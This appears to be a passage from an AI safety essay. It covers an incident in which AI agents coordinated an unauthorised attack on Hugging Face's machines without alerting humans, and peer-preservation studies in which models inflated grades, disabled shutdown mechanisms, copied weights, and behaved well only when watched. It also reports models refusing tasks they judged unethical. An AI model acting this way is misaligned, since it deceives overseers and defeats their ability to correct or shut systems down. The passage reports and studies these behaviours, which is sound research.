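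Some went further and volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, most often when they thought they had little to lose. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with pressure, and often chose those with little working time left. Several volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that thinks it will probably fail anyway needs only slight concern for its peers to help them. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high.

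The agents also built institutions. Within a few days they had assignments, personal mailboxes, rules about who could change shared files, and vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 sent 429 signed messages. These are much the same aids to cooperation that Dafoe and colleagues recommend, but they didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. The agents may not have invented everything on the spot, since OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

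### Objections inside the group

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied.

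Objections like these rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered doing so. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

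OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were operating under reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is some reassurance about those products, but it depends on outside monitoring, and almost none of it comes from the agents themselves.

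An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, according to a shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026). Most of the participants were therefore copies of one model. Their cooperation is consistent with Hendrycks's expectation that related AI systems would favour one another, but their common aim explains it just as well. The incident doesn't show that models from rival companies would unite against people.

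### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A group can solve its own social dilemma and leave others worse off. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and their mutual cooperation also takes 10 points from an outsider. If both cooperate instead of defecting, their joint payoff rises from 2 to 6, but the total for all three parties falls from 2 to −4. A researcher who recorded only the agents' moves would report perfect cooperation and miss the outsider's loss.

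None of the repeated games described above measures losses to outsiders, so a model's 90% cooperation rate with other models is not evidence that a group of them would be safe for people. It might mean that the group could act together more effectively. Human altruism, too, has often extended only to members of the same group. Critics of the adversarial view need evidence that AI systems cooperate with humans, including when helping humans means letting down another AI.

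### Protecting other models from shutdown

Several experiments in 2026 posed that choice. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models from several companies ordinary office tasks, such as grading another AI agent's work or moving files off an old server. Doing the task as instructed would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. The researchers only let each model learn how it had worked with the other agent before, and never told it to protect that agent.

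All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. Rates reached 99% in some cases. Models protected the other agent more if it had cooperated in the past, but they also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative. They resisted their own shutdown more when another agent was present. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other agent.

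*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, repeated part of the study with five of the models and at least 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. The direction of the effect was the same in most tasks, but its size was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models tended to do it more than larger ones.

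The replication's most useful addition was a set of runs in which a low grade would get a human employee fired instead of getting an AI agent shut down. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. The apparent loyalty among AIs may therefore be a more general leniency towards colleagues, which models could have learned from human writing. This is mildly encouraging for those who hope that AI will pick up human kindness. But an agent that falsifies a report to save a colleague, human or AI, is still deceiving the person who asked for it.

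Training may also change the form of this behaviour without reducing it. The replication examined one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. The model's combined rate of misbehaviour stayed between about 15% and 18%, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% and the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5%. A developer who tested only for copying would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

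Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes objected openly instead, refusing the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Such refusals can also interfere with human control, so the researchers recorded them separately. A refusal is easier to deal with than a falsified grade, because the person in charge knows about the disagreement and can give the job to someone else.
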